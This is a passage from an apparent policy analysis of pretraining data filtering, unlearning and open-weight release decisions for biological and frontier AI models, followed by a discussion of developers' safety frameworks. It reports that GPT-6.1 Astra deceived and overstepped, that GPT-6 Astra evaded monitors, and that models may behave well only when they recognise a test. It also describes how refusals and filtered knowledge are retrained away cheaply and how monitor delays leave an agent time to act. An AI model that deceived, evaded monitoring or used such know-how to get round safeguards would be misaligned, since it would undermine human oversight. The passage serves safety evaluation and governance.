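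The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of telltale terms, which the researchers used a language model to draw up from about 24,000 documents on the subject. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a companion post by the research group that led the work, the list had about 6,000 terms and the collection to be filtered had more than 400 million documents. About 90% of documents contained too few of the terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier could check the rest and reject those it classified as dangerous. One version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document flagged by the list, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A less strict version used the classifier in the last phase of training and dropped about 5% of that phase's documents. The classifier needed less than 1% of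 the computing power used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the loss with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on harmless facts closely related to the dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, when chance is 25%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that never presents the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had gone through erasure. Filtering had only minor effects on general knowledge, reading, common sense, and school and college biology.

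The erasure method was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues then tried several ways to recover the knowledge.

| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Filtered model | Model after circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| More training on unrelated text | No change | Knowledge soon returned |
| More training on the excluded subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
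| Answer supplied in the prompt | Used the answer | Largely failed to use it |
| More training on the subject, with the answer supplied | Used the answer | Used the answer |

A step is one adjustment of the parameters. The longest attack used about 305 million tokens. The result for unrelated text means that a company with no bad intentions could train an erased model further on its own documents and bring the dangerous knowledge back without noticing.

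Filtering failed as a safeguard when the answer was in the prompt, because the filtered models lacked only the facts and could still read. O'Brien and colleagues gave them 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. This is a serious gap because many assistants can search the web. The researchers reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can also explain what it finds to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand it. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model closed the gap, except when an attacker both supplied the answers and trained the model further.

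Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is the bigger obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and exams. They also expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of that effort an attacker could skip.

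Even so, the experiment showed that training can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge, at least for facts of this kind in a model of this size. The model's score on one test of harmful knowledge fell to chance, while its ordinary abilities barely changed.

Filtering may not work as well against bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents but can pick up a tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, without any particular document. If they are right, filtering would have done little for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults were tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the training data to confuse the model further. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered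 models' exam scores.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents.

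At the filter setting Anthropic chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which Anthropic reports as a 33% reduction. Tests of prose, code, general knowledge and natural science showed no significant drop. The results for mathematics were noisier.

The fall is too large to be due to chance, but it is small in practical terms. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 25% + 75% × *k*. By this formula, *k* was about 12% for the unfiltered model and about 8% for the filtered one. The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, and the filtered one still had about two-thirds as much. Anthropic described the model only as medium-sized, so readers can't tell how its size compares with that of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

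Anthropic had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers that would filter its training data, so it had a language model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions classified these invented documents best, but it was too expensive to run on everything. A much smaller trained classifier did almost as well. When Anthropic used the small classifier to flag documents and Sonnet to check them, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Real documents probably differ from invented ones in ways that the instructions didn't cover. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy on a test set, and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

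Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore what the filter had removed, and left that to future work.

### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

Evo 2 learns from DNA by predicting the next letter, much as a language model learns from text. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its training data contained 9 trillion letters from every domain of life. The developers published the model, the code and the data. They excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. They did this to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses", as quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025).

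At first the exclusion seemed to work. When users asked Evo 2 for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the model also became worse at predicting the properties of human viruses.

Black and colleagues tested how long this would last if someone trained the model further. They trained a version with 7 billion parameters on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. Their main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives a perplexity of 4.

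| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 viruses used in training | 12 other human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Trained further on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Trained further on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The published model was barely better than guessing. Further training taught it the 110 viruses well, but it improved only a little on the other 12, and the difference between it and the version trained on bacterial viruses could be due to chance. In a separate test, the retrained model had to pick out important mutations in a virus it had never seen. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. So further training partly reversed the exclusion, but this attempt recovered much less capability than an attacker could get from existing software.

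In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found a more basic weakness. They fitted a simple formula to the numbers that Evo 2 computes internally, without changing the model, and used it to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.16 with laboratory results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A protein model whose developers had excluded nothing from its training data did about as well. Evo 2's own output scored only 0.03 on a similar test. The model therefore had some of the knowledge even though it had not been trained on the viruses, probably because viral genes follow many of the same rules as other genes.

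Wei and colleagues also found that the effects of brief further training carried over easily to close relatives of the viruses used, but poorly or not at all to more distant ones. They think the model's abilities are still too limited for anyone to exploit readily, since even the recovered predictions were weak.

Retraining such models is coming to require less skill. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the retraining of Evo 2 over one weekend in March 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the work and never refused. The experiment cost about $760. Lukosiute was helped by code for training Evo 2 further, which other researchers had published since the original study. As in that study, the improvement on unseen viruses could be due to chance.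 Righetti and colleagues consider the present danger low because better public models exist for such tasks, but they worry about stronger models whose developers rely on the same protection.

### Whether filtering works better in larger models

The studies of Evo 2 couldn't establish how much capability excluding the data had removed, because they had no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained pairs of protein models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

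The filter had a greater effect on larger models because they learn more from the same data and so lose more when it is removed. Between the smallest and largest models, the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in those trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231 respectively.

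Restoring the ability cost little at every model size. For between $47 and $79 of computing, training on the excluded proteins brought the largest model back to the level of its unfiltered counterpart. Even training on permitted, non-viral laboratory data recovered part of the lost ability.

Recovery cost more for larger models, and the researchers think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. If the same share applied to a language model that cost $100 million to pretrain, recovery would cost about $440,000. This is only a rough estimate, because language models may behave quite differently from protein models. That sum would deter a lone amateur but not a government or a well-funded group.

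Rathi and Radford found the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the related subject of biology. They also filtered individual tokens, because a harmless document can contain a few revealing sentences. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English pages, for example.

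The largest token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other areas, and it was ten times more resistant to retraining than a model treated with a leading erasure method. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers had feared that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

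In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a method that keeps the knowledge but makes it removable, using models of up to 5 billion parameters. They add small modules to the network and steer what the model learns about a subject such as virology into one of them. The developer can then switch that module off for the public and leave it on for approved researchers. With the module off, the model performs much like one trained on filtered data. The tests included cybersecurity, so this is also an early attempt at the separation that Anthropic and OpenAI did not report trying.

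All of these models are far smaller than the most advanced ones. The trend in size is encouraging, but a highly capable model might work out missing facts from general biology or find them with a search tool. None of these experiments tested a model capable enough to do either. Developers also don't always apply existing methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

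### A file that nobody can recall

Anthropic cut off every user's access to Fable 5 three days after launching it in June 2026. A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives up that option, because people download and copy them, and the developer can't get the copies back if someone later discovers a danger.

Once a model's parameters are published, safeguards outside the model no longer apply. Any remaining protection has to be in the parameters, and an attacker can try to remove it in private for as long as they like. OpenAI could watch for repeated attempts to get past Astra's refusals, but an attacker who has a published model can train the refusals away.

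The protection also has to withstand methods that don't exist yet. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone finds an easy way to undo it, the chance that it lasts five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A company with a closed model can respond to each new attack with a new filter, but a published model file stays the same. In the weekend experiment with Evo 2, the model hadn't changed since Black and colleagues tested it, but coding agents had made the work easier.

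Open release has benefits, including for safety. Outsiders discovered the weaknesses in Evo 2's data exclusion because they could examine the model directly. Smaller laboratories can also adapt a published model to their own research without asking a company's permission. But a developer can't undo an open release, so it needs better evidence beforehand than it would for a closed one. It also needs to test what the model could be modified to do, as well as what it does at release.

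### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI attempted such a test in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open language model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers played the role of an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

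The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities, which shows how little refusal training protects a published model. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, using a web browser and data from experts, and the other in hacking.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, its own closed model, and of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which people could already download. It had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, which a model reaches in biology when it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

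The maliciously trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally did a little better than the open models. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit group, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The version trained for hacking hardly improved, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

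Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was already public, but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then released the model.

This study was a much better basis for a decision than counting refusals, and the release was defensible on the evidence available at the time. Some of the study's errors favoured caution. For example, the researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Other errors made it look less dangerous. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Much of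 the gain in biology came from the browser, and people who have the model's weights can now connect it to better tools than OpenAI had in 2025.

The comparison with existing open models has another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every developer shows that its model is only three points more dangerous than the last one, ten releases add 30 points without anyone deciding to allow that increase. A fixed limit, such as the High threshold, doesn't rise with each release.

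The study's results also suggest that filtering does little good unless it removes nearly all the relevant documents. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered this way. This may be because the remaining documents still covered most of the subject, as half the textbooks on it would.

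### Retrain, start again or withhold

A developer that finds dangerous biological knowledge in a finished model seldom needs to retrain from scratch if it keeps the parameters private. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers and monitoring, and fix these safeguards as new attacks appear. Training the model to remove the knowledge may also be worthwhile, but if customers can fine-tune the model, the developer should check that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't restore the knowledge.

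It is best to exclude data before the next pretraining run, because excluding it afterwards means paying for the whole run again. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier added less than 1% to the cost of training. Anthropic's result is a reason to try the filter on a small model first, since a plausible filter can achieve very little. OpenAI's result is a reason not to settle for removing only some of the dangerous data.

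A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters should combine exclusion with erasure, because exclusion helps but isn't enough. It should then attack the model with further training, search tools and supplied documents, both separately and together, because no defence in *Deep Ignorance* withstood the combination. If the most capable version it can produce this way comes close to its own threshold, it should withhold the parameters and offer the model as a service. It needs to leave a margin because attackers will have years to improve on its attempt.

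Specialised biological models are the hardest to protect by training. The excluded sequences are mostly public, the models are small, and restoring the ability has cost less than a laptop. For a powerful model of this kind, excluding data delays an attacker but isn't enough by itself to justify open release. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers verify who their users are and that governments secure new datasets on dangerous viruses. They also recommend that governments require companies that make DNA to screen orders, which would still work if every safeguard in the model had failed.

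Exclusion also has a drawback that tests of unrelated abilities don't measure. Black and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines, which matters most in a pandemic. Restricted release can give vaccine researchers this knowledge, and so could removable modules if they work in larger models, but a filtered public model can't.

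## Criteria for dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models

The biology experiments measured what training could remove and how easily an attacker could restore it. Developers that withdrew or restricted real capabilities published much less. The table compares their decisions, and its "claim" column shows which of five claims each developer may be making: fixes failed, nobody could verify a fix, no correct answer exists, the harm would remain even without errors, or a fix would destroy the useful capability.

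| Case | Harm | Fixes tried | Evidence the developer published | Claim | Action | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's résumé scorer | Lower scores for women | Edited out known penalties | None | Nobody could verify a fix | Project closed | Automated screening returned |
| Google Photos | Ape labels on Black people | Promised, no details | No error rates | Closest to "nobody could verify" | Labels blocked | Still blocked in 2023 |
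| Smart Compose | Wrong pronouns | Several workarounds | No error rates | Fixes failed | Pronouns blocked | Google still studying the bias in 2019 |
| Gemini's images of people | Wrong people in historical scenes | New image model, better tests | Some results for the new model | None | Paused | Back after six months |
| Twitter's cropping | Some people favoured over others | None reported | Measured rates and code | Harm would remain without errors | Removed in stages | Most photos shown whole |
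| Microsoft's emotion detection | Unreliable claims about feelings | None reported | Reasons, no error rates | No correct answer | Withdrawn from customers | Kept in Microsoft's accessibility apps |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping | Not disclosed | Two results, no figures | None | Release cancelled | GPT-6.2 seven weeks later |
| Mythos Preview | Help for attackers | None reported | Detailed tests of ability | Useful and harmful skill are hard to separate | Restricted release | Access widened |
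| GPT-6 Astra's hacking | Help for attackers | Refusal training | Refusal rates, tests of ability | None | Advanced use restricted | Rest of the model released |

None of these developers published failure rates measured before and after an unsuccessful fix. Twitter came closest because it measured the harm, but it did not report trying to retrain the model. The cases therefore give reasons for giving up on training, but no tested rule for deciding when to do so.

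Users usually lost little when developers withdrew the older products, and the errors were easy to see. Advanced models may hide their failures. Customers also want Mythos for the same skill that makes it dangerous, whereas no customer wanted the harmful mistake in Google Photos.

Withdrawal also protects people less than it used to, because a model can do harm before any customer has it, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. The developer of an advanced model has to decide what to train and what its own staff may use, as well as what to sell.

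### What the written rules require

Several developers have written policies for such decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists conditions for halting development as one element these policies share. The developers commit to stop if a worrying capability emerges before they have the right protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It addresses three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what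 safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions. The listed options do not include concluding that training cannot make a capability safe. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. In the change log, OpenAI writes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

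The halting rule had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By the time OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, its two-week training pause was over, but it was still holding back its largest planned run.

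OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. On 1 September OpenAI applied the 2025 thresholds, rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The rule had led to a slowdown rather than a full halt. That may have been enough, but outsiders cannot check because the 2025 text sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that text, had already noted that the framework set no level of assurance for safeguards, and concluded that it was not "much of a commitment".

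OpenAI has since moved towards stricter control of training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause, for example by removing one element of the training at a time to see whether the behaviour disappears.

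A veto lets one cautious person stop a run, but it includes no criterion for when to do so. OpenAI's statement that it would withhold further scaling if monitoring degraded too far also lacks a clear criterion. It would be easier to hold the company to this promise if it specified a limit, such as the minimum share of staged sabotage attempts that the monitors must catch.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. It has no separate threshold for hacking, the capability at issue in the year's best-known restricted release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk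 anyway, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Elsewhere, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

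GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if its protections were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise because a careful developer that stops alone may let the least careful ones set the pace. Its new commitments to delay therefore do not cover a close race with careless rivals, the situation that led it to drop the promise.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the external release of any model that reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, and the company's own governance bodies review it. The framework extends these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

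The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit about withdrawing models. Developers that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise they must act, for instance by withholding, restricting or recalling the model. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) describes this document as an account of how its practices fit the EU code and Californian law, and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

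None of the four sets of rules specifies when a developer should stop trying to fix a model through training. A developer that finds its safeguards inadequate may retrain the model any number of times until a version passes.

### Five tests for giving up on training

No developer has adopted the following tests as a set. They combine the reasons behind the earlier decisions, adapted to advanced models.

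- Several different fixes have failed on fresh tests, meaning tests that nobody used in training.
- The tolerable failure rate is lower than any practical test can verify.
- The fix does not survive further training that the developer should expect.
- Removing the harmful ability costs too much of the useful one.
- Outside safeguards do not close the remaining gap.

If any one of the conditions about training is met, the developer has a reason to stop relying on training. The developer should withhold the capability only if safeguards outside the model, such as filters or access rules, also fall short. If those safeguards are enough only among approved users, the developer should restrict the release to those users.

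The list leaves out Microsoft's reason for withdrawing emotion detection because a dangerous capability usually does have a correct answer, such as whether an exploit works. Twitter's reason still applies in a different form, because a model that writes flawless exploits would do more harm than one that writes clumsy ones. The test of useful and harmful abilities covers this.

Each test needs a numerical pass mark that the developer sets in advance. Otherwise a developer under pressure to release can keep trying until a model passes by chance. Suppose a model still misbehaves in 1% of risky tasks, and the test has 100 tasks. The model has a 37% chance of passing without a failure. If the developer trains five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 90%, even though none is better than the others. The developer should run its chosen version through a larger final test that is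 used only once.

How quickly the fixes are improving the model matters more than how many have failed. To get from a failure rate of 8% to one in 10,000, a developer needs ten fixes if each halves the rate, but 64 if each cuts it by only a tenth. At a week per fix, that takes ten weeks in the first case and more than a year in the second. A team that knows why its fixes are failing can reasonably stop trying sooner.

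### How much a clean test can prove

If a model fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

The table applies this to an invented company whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, with each test costing a dollar.

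| Serious failures the company can accept | Rate per task | Clean tests needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 a day | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $30 million |
| 1 a year | 1 in 3.65 billion | 11 billion | $11 billion |

The company could confirm the first rate easily and the second with effort, but it could not confirm the third. So whether verification is possible depends on how bad a failure would be. An agent that sometimes fails to report a skipped step belongs near the top of the table, and one that might attack a hospital's network belongs at the bottom.

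Safeguards outside the model can make a strict target achievable. If a monitor stops 99% of serious failures, a company that can accept one a day can let the model attempt 100 a day. It then needs 300,000 tests of the model without a serious failure, instead of 30 million. It also has to test the monitor, but catching all of 300 staged failures would put the monitor's miss rate below about 1%. This works only if the monitor catches real failures as reliably as staged ones. GPT-6 Astra was able to evade monitors in OpenAI's tests, which is a reason not to assume that.

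The 3/*n* limit also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Suppose it recognises a test with probability *a*, always behaves well when it does, and fails at rate *p* otherwise. Only about (1 − *a*)*n* of the tests then reveal anything, and the limit becomes

*p* ≤ 3/((1 − *a*)*n*).

A company that ignored the possibility of its model recognising tests would conclude from 300,000 clean tests that the model attempts at most 100 serious failures a day. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, the true number could be 1,000 a day, and if it recognised 99%, it could be 10,000.

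The company doesn't know how often the model recognises a test, which is the harder problem. Counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives only a minimum, since it can recognise one without mentioning it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models are getting better at working out when someone is watching, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

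OpenAI's framework deals with a related problem, models that hide their abilities during tests. One of its options is to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. That doesn't work well for misbehaviour, because the most conservative assumption would be that the model misbehaves whenever it is sure nobody is testing it, and no agent could pass under that assumption. Developers therefore have to make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real work, and to monitor real use. Where they can't rely on either, they can limit the agent's permissions.

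### Further training, lost usefulness and outside safeguards

A fix has to survive further training, which may come from the developer's own updates, customers' fine-tuning or, if the model's parameters are released, an attacker. At OpenAI, allowing fine-tuning or releasing a model's parameters can already require a new assessment. The developer should set a budget in that assessment, such as $1 million for computing and expert help, and count the fix as failed if a team with that budget can restore the dangerous capability.

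A developer that claims it can't remove a harmful skill without losing a useful one should have to try. It could, for instance, require a fix to cut success at building attacks by 90% while reducing success at repairing software by no more than 5%. The claim that the two skills are inseparable remains a guess until someone publishes such an experiment on a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's framework is a useful starting point for judging outside safeguards because it treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as different threats. Against a malicious user, a developer can argue that the model resists misuse, that monitoring catches the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, vetting users does little, but the developer can argue that the model follows instructions even when they are vague, that oversight catches harmful actions,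 or that the system makes them impossible.

In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity during training. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore have up to an hour before the work was paused, long enough for some attacks to succeed. The monitoring that OpenAI later described for Astra's public release stops suspicious activity automatically, which removes most of that delay for the activity it detects. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI put at about 20% of the computing it monitored.

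A decision to withhold a model can also become outdated quickly. Nine weeks after holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic trusted its classifiers enough to release a similarly capable model.

### Amazon and GPT-6.1 Astra under these tests

Amazon's case does not meet the standard for repeated failure, because the reporting describes edits to known penalties but no series of different fixes with results on fresh tests. Verification was not impossible either, because the team needed to measure an average gap between men and women, which takes far fewer tests than ruling out a rare disaster. If about half of each group gets a high score, 4,800 men and 4,800 women with comparable qualifications are enough to measure the gap to within two percentage points. Scoring 9,600 résumés takes very little computing, but agreeing on whose qualifications were comparable would have been hard.

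The tests therefore don't support the claim that training could never have fixed the scorer. Amazon was still right to close it if its recommendations were as poor as reported. Closing it would have been wrong if every model Amazon meant to use had shown a gap below a limit the company set beforehand, and if evidence had also shown that candidates with high scores did well in the job.

The public record on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that training had failed. But to cancel one version, OpenAI only needed to know that it was worse than the model its customers already had. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2% requires about 2,300 tasks per model, which OpenAI can easily run.

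The cancellation would look wrong if the full figures showed that the regressions were within the range of chance, or that they disappeared when users gave explicit instructions. OpenAI should have released a repaired version only if it could show that the model did at least as well as GPT-6 Astra on new tests, including some written by outsiders. To justify abandoning autonomous agents altogether, OpenAI would need evidence that a series of different fixes had all failed, and that evidence is missing here.

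### What theory can and cannot settle

Some researchers have tried to prove that training or filtering can never make a model safe. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where the bad part has a small weight *α*. A prompt that is more typical of the bad part makes the model's next words more likely to come from it. If each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by e^*β*, the bad part becomes the more likely one after about

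*n* = ln((1 − *α*)/*α*)/*β* sentences.

With *β* = 1 and *α* at one in a million, it takes a 14-sentence prompt to bring out the behaviour. Training that makes the bad part another million times rarer raises the number only to 28. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves some prompt that will bring it out.

The proof assumes that the two parts are distinguishable in the right way and that the attacker can use a long enough prompt. It guarantees that such a prompt exists but doesn't show that anyone can find it easily. It also doesn't account for anything outside the model, such as a monitor that could detect the long prompt. Making a model willing to discuss a subject also doesn't give it knowledge that was missing from its training data.

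*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. The paper also gives related results for filters that check a model's answers.

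This result is a good reason not to rely on a filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. But it concerns the worst case, and it doesn't rule out a monitor with as much computing power as the model, or limits on who may use the model. Neither proof estimates how often harm would occur or how serious it would be, and both could apply to a chatbot whose worst behaviour is swearing. A developer that withdrew every model the proofs cover would also withdraw harmless ones, so the decision still depends on measurements of the particular capability.

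### Objections to fixed criteria

Developers can train towards any test they know about. Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules partly for a related reason. In 2024 it stopped relying on prespecified evaluations because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and it now considers fixed lists of future controls too rigid. Its alternative also has problems. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

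A developer can fix the standard by publishing the tolerable failure rate, the number of attempts and the name of the tester, and still let the tester write new tasks in secret. Fixed commitments also put more pressure on a company to prepare than judgement does. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes the original aim as creating "forcing functions". If a company has declared it unsafe to train a model without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to build those protections in time. They have less reason to hurry if the company can revise the requirement at the last minute.

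The objection about less careful rivals is more serious, because if one developer withholds a capability and another sells it without safeguards, the public is exposed to the danger anyway and the careful company loses influence. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. To do this, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

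Keeping safeguards stronger than a weak rival's is not a demanding condition by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and remain ahead while letting through nine times as many attempts. Any real limit has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI would judge its own compliance. GovAI prefers that a company give an honest account of its constraints rather than make promises it won't keep, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

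Competition is a stronger reason to keep training dangerous models than to release them. A developer can keep much of its influence by training such a model, studying it and offering it to approved defenders without selling it to everyone, as Anthropic did in April. Even if a rival has already released the same capability, the developer should release its own model only if the total risk is within a fixed limit.

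A fixed criterion could also turn a temporary failure into a permanent ban, as may have happened with Google's ape labels. This objection is the easiest to meet, because developers can set a date to retest each capability they withhold, and retest sooner if a new training method or base model appears. The date should trigger a test, not a release, so that a developer can't just wait for the restriction to expire.

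### The argument over unreleased models

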